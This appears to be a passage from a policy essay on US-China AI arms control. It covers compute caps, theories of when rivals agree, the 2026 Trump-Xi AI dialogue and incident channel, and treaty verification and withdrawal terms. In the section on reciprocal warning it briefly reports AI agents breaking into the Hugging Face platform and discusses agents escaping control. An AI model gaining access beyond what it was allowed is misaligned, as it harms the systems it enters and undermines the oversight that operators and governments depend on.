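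The second row is probably closest to the present. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying in September that America led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and was "not going to be putting on brakes". Finke uses an estimate of about seven months. If that is more accurate, the United States would give up less by accepting a limit than Trump thinks.

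What the agreement limits also affects which government will object to it. An equal cap on training FLOP, set near what American companies already use, would let Chinese developers catch up in training compute while American developers had little room to increase theirs. A freeze on chip stocks would instead preserve the American lead.

Two recent articles disagree about what China wants. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China favours limits because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the opposite worry, that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The type of limit may explain the disagreement, since China could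 welcome an equal cap and reject a freeze on chips.

The example also shows why supporters of a deal stress the danger of the race. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers. According to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), Ferguson wants the United States and China to move quickly to a détente built on AI arms control. Koonin, a physicist and former American energy official, doubts that such restraint would last, because the temptation to defect grows as AI becomes more decisive in war.

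### When adversaries have agreed

Rivals sometimes find a limit that both prefer to a race. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when political change in one country makes its rival less sure how it will behave. The change might be a new leader, a different cabinet or public unrest, and the rival doesn't have to think it is for the better.

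An example shows how uncertainty could help. Suppose A gains from mutual restraint but loses if B cheats. Monitoring reduces that loss, but it costs A something even when B complies, partly because B's inspectors learn A's secrets. The numbers are again invented:

- Informal restraint is worth 3 to A if B complies and −5 if B cheats.
- A treaty in which each side reports on itself is worth 2.8 or −2.7.
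- A treaty with intrusive inspections is worth 2 or −1.

Having no restraint at all counts as 0.

| A's estimate of the chance that B would cheat | Informal restraint | Self-reporting | Inspections | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | Treaty with self-reporting |
| 60% | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | Treaty with inspections |
| 90% | −4.2 | −2.2 | −0.7 | No restraint |

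If A was confident in B and becomes less so, it moves from the first row to the second and wants a light treaty. Vaynman calls this path hedging. If A was nearly certain that B would cheat and becomes less certain, it moves from the last row to the third. Vaynman calls this path risking, because A still thinks B will probably cheat but now considers a treaty with inspections worth the risk.

Jervis expected cooperation to be easier when the security dilemma is mild. In Vaynman's account, a mild rivalry leads to lightly monitored agreements, and governments in an intense rivalry can still reach agreement but need intrusive inspections.

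The INF Treaty is her main example of risking. In 1987, American officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 midterm elections. The theory also has statistical support. Vaynman (2014), in a doctoral dissertation with the same title as the book, analysed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences.

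It is harder to show that uncertainty was the cause, because a new leader may want an agreement more than the last one did. Gorbachev needed relief from military spending and thought inspections less dangerous than his generals claimed, so he might have signed even if Washington had understood him perfectly. Political change is also common, so someone looking back at a treaty can usually find some.

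The theory predicts that an agreement to limit compute would follow the risking path. Many American officials and analysts seem to be near the bottom of the table. Dodge and Hochberg, for instance, write that Beijing "intends to cheat". An agreement would then need something to make Washington less sure that Beijing intends to cheat, and inspections intrusive enough to be worth the risk. Those inspections could expose commercial and military secrets in the data centres, which would lower the values in the inspections column.

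Most of the visible political change in 2026 has been in the United States. The Republicans suffered losses in the November midterm elections, and one Democratic member of the House, Yassamin Ansari, has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA. Beijing therefore has more reason to be unsure about Washington than the reverse, which is the opposite of what is needed if American distrust is the main obstacle. The Republican losses may not matter much, however. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that they had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. A change of leader in Beijing, or a new American president in 2029, would be a better test of the theory.

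### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In Washington in September they agreed to hold the dialogue by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

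In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was being set up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He has also suggested that they might discuss AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

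The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a version in which AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips in other countries.

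Neither government has offered to slow down AI development. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, although he also said that "we have to watch it". Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, which is compatible with developing it as fast as possible. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. China's latest five-year plan, quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

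At home, the Trump administration relies on the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. CNA (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and set these dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for checking that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
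| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these arrangements limits training compute, and none lets either government check what the other says. The dialogue is a forum, and the channel would carry warnings. The understanding on military decisions covers how armed forces use AI, not how powerful it becomes. The accord's auditors will work for American companies and have no duties to China. They could still be useful later, because a government needs reliable information about its own companies before it can declare anything to a rival.

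### Changing what each side gains

Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions if China refuses a mutual agreement to slow AI development. In the second row of the opening example, the two governments together demanded 1.7 more than there was to divide. A deal becomes possible if the threatened restrictions would leave China at least 1.7 worse off.

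However, China has to believe the threat. If the restrictions also reduce the American payoff by 1, then once China has refused a deal, the United States does better racing without them (7.2) than with them (6.2). Restrictions that slow Chinese AI are more credible. If they raise the American chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent, they add 0.9 to the value of racing, which offsets most of that loss. But China may then doubt that the United States would lift them after a deal. Iraq similarly had little reason to cooperate with inspectors once it believed that sanctions would continue whatever it did.

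China can also restrict trade. It put export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November chip rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. But one economist told the newspaper that China badly needs to stop the "spiral" of new export controls, so an offer to hold back further controls might achieve something without a trade war.

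The larger difficulty is that trade pressure works on the country that is behind in AI, but the American government has to want a limit before it will threaten anyone to get one, and the current government doesn't. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower AI development. That removes one argument against a limit that an American president would otherwise face at home, but the belief that America is winning remains.

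Reciprocal warning requires much less of the leader. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, both governments gain from Beijing quickly learning that it was an accident, whichever country is ahead. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing on warnings. He thinks the channel would also need technical staff. An obvious trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

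A warning can still reveal something valuable, such as what an unreleased model can do, so governments may delay it or leave out the useful details. A warning also comes after the accident, while the duty to declare large training runs, described earlier, would give notice before a run began. But that duty would require the leader to tell its rival much more about its plans.

War on the Rocks treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand without limiting their weapons. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The two countries agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk. The centres' work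 expanded to cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

These measures lasted for decades and cost little, but it is hard to show that they led to arms control. The first limits on missiles came nine years after the hotline, when both countries had better satellites and other reasons to negotiate. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped supplying the information on its armed forces that a European agreement called for. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. For AI, such measures would probably help a future limit mainly by requiring officials to agree on terms, identify the right people on the other side and learn whether the other government answers truthfully.

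In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies that joined might charge governments higher prices and keep access to valuable markets. These benefits give firms a reason to cooperate that a cap does not, but the cartel wouldn't stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

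### Can a treaty count and cap a general-purpose technology?

Dodge and Hochberg think a cap would fail even if both governments wanted one. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons to which negotiators can apply "count-and-cap" rules. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing attack at noon, and no inspector would see any change in a country's inventory. What countries compete over, they argue, is industrial capacity: computing power, chip factories, engineers and electricity. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.)

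The best reply starts from their own recommendation that the United States and its allies control exports of chips and chip-making tools, and access to cloud computing. That policy depends on officials being able to count chips, track them and restrict where they go. Inspectors under an agreement would count the same chips, with the advantage of being allowed into the buildings that house them. Dodge and Hochberg show how badly unilateral controls can leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Such leaks would also be a problem for a treaty, but they do not show that chips cannot be counted.

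A compute cap applies whatever a model is for, whether drafting legal briefs or carrying out phishing attacks. Nuclear inspectors likewise account for uranium that could end up in a reactor or a bomb.

This reply leaves two parts of the objection unanswered. Nobody can count ideas or easily track copied weights, so a limit on chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Restraint would also mean giving up many benefits, because AI has so many uses. Koonin argues that governments would be asking their citizens to give up better medical diagnosis, faster drug development and economic growth, and that doctors, farmers and software developers would oppose this in a way they never opposed limits on nuclear weapons. A high cap that leaves existing models and smaller training runs alone would deprive the public of much less than a halt would, but supporters would still have to defend giving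 up whatever the forbidden models might have done.

Koonin prefers narrow agreements on uses that are very harmful and have few benefits, such as AI systems for designing biological weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. Governments give up little by accepting such agreements, but compliance is harder to check than he implies, because a government can put a general-purpose model to such a use without building anything an inspector could see.

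Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key parts of the chip supply will halve in five to ten years. They see this as a reason to restrict exports more tightly. It could equally be a reason to negotiate while the United States has more to offer and more to threaten with, unless its leaders expect to win before that control weakens.

### Objectives, exits and other members

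China might accept second place for five years but not forever, so the terms on which an agreement ends affect who will sign it. Finke surveyed the ending and withdrawal rules in eight sets of arms and environmental agreements and found none that specified which achievements would end the agreement. The rules mostly covered what happens when a dissatisfied party wants to leave.

A compute cap would need more than this, because governments would expect to raise or drop it once AI became safe enough. They may want the cap to prevent different problems, including loss of control over AI, terrorism, military surprise and unemployment, and progress on one doesn't resolve the others. Finke considers several conditions for relaxing the cap, each with a weakness.

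| Condition | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A period without serious AI incidents | Fairly easy to check | Someone who wants to keep the cap could cause an incident, and safety under the cap doesn't prove safety without it |
| Approval by a council of experts | Considers the risk itself | Governments may weigh the risks differently and resent losing the decision |
| A joint international AI project | Reduces the pressure to race | A country whose membership is required could block the change by staying out |

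Finke leaves the choice to the new organisation described earlier. His first priority is that the condition accurately reflects the real danger, followed by each country's freedom to decide and then ease of checking. A government that distrusts its rival might reverse that order.

The notice period for withdrawal determines how much warning the other parties get. The ABM Treaty and START I required six months' notice, New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty two years. The four months that Finke proposes is shorter than the notice period in about 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. If a party kept to the cap until its notice ran out, and then used 100,000 declared chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the other parties would have almost nine months from the announcement of withdrawal to the end of the run. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have little more than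 four months. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI.

He assumes that the members would be China and the NATO countries. That would include the Netherlands, home of ASML, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which are also important to the chip supply. Taiwan, home of TSMC, is the hardest case, because Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. A separate arrangement might work, since the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a member.

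Countries that host data centres would also have to cooperate, since a developer could rent chips there for a forbidden training run. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the American rules of November require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Under a compute limit, American companies' sites in these countries would need the same checks as everyone else's. The hosts would have to accept inspectors and customer checks for the sake of a deal between two larger powers. The most obvious way to win their cooperation would be to guarantee them access to chips and threaten to withdraw it if they refused.
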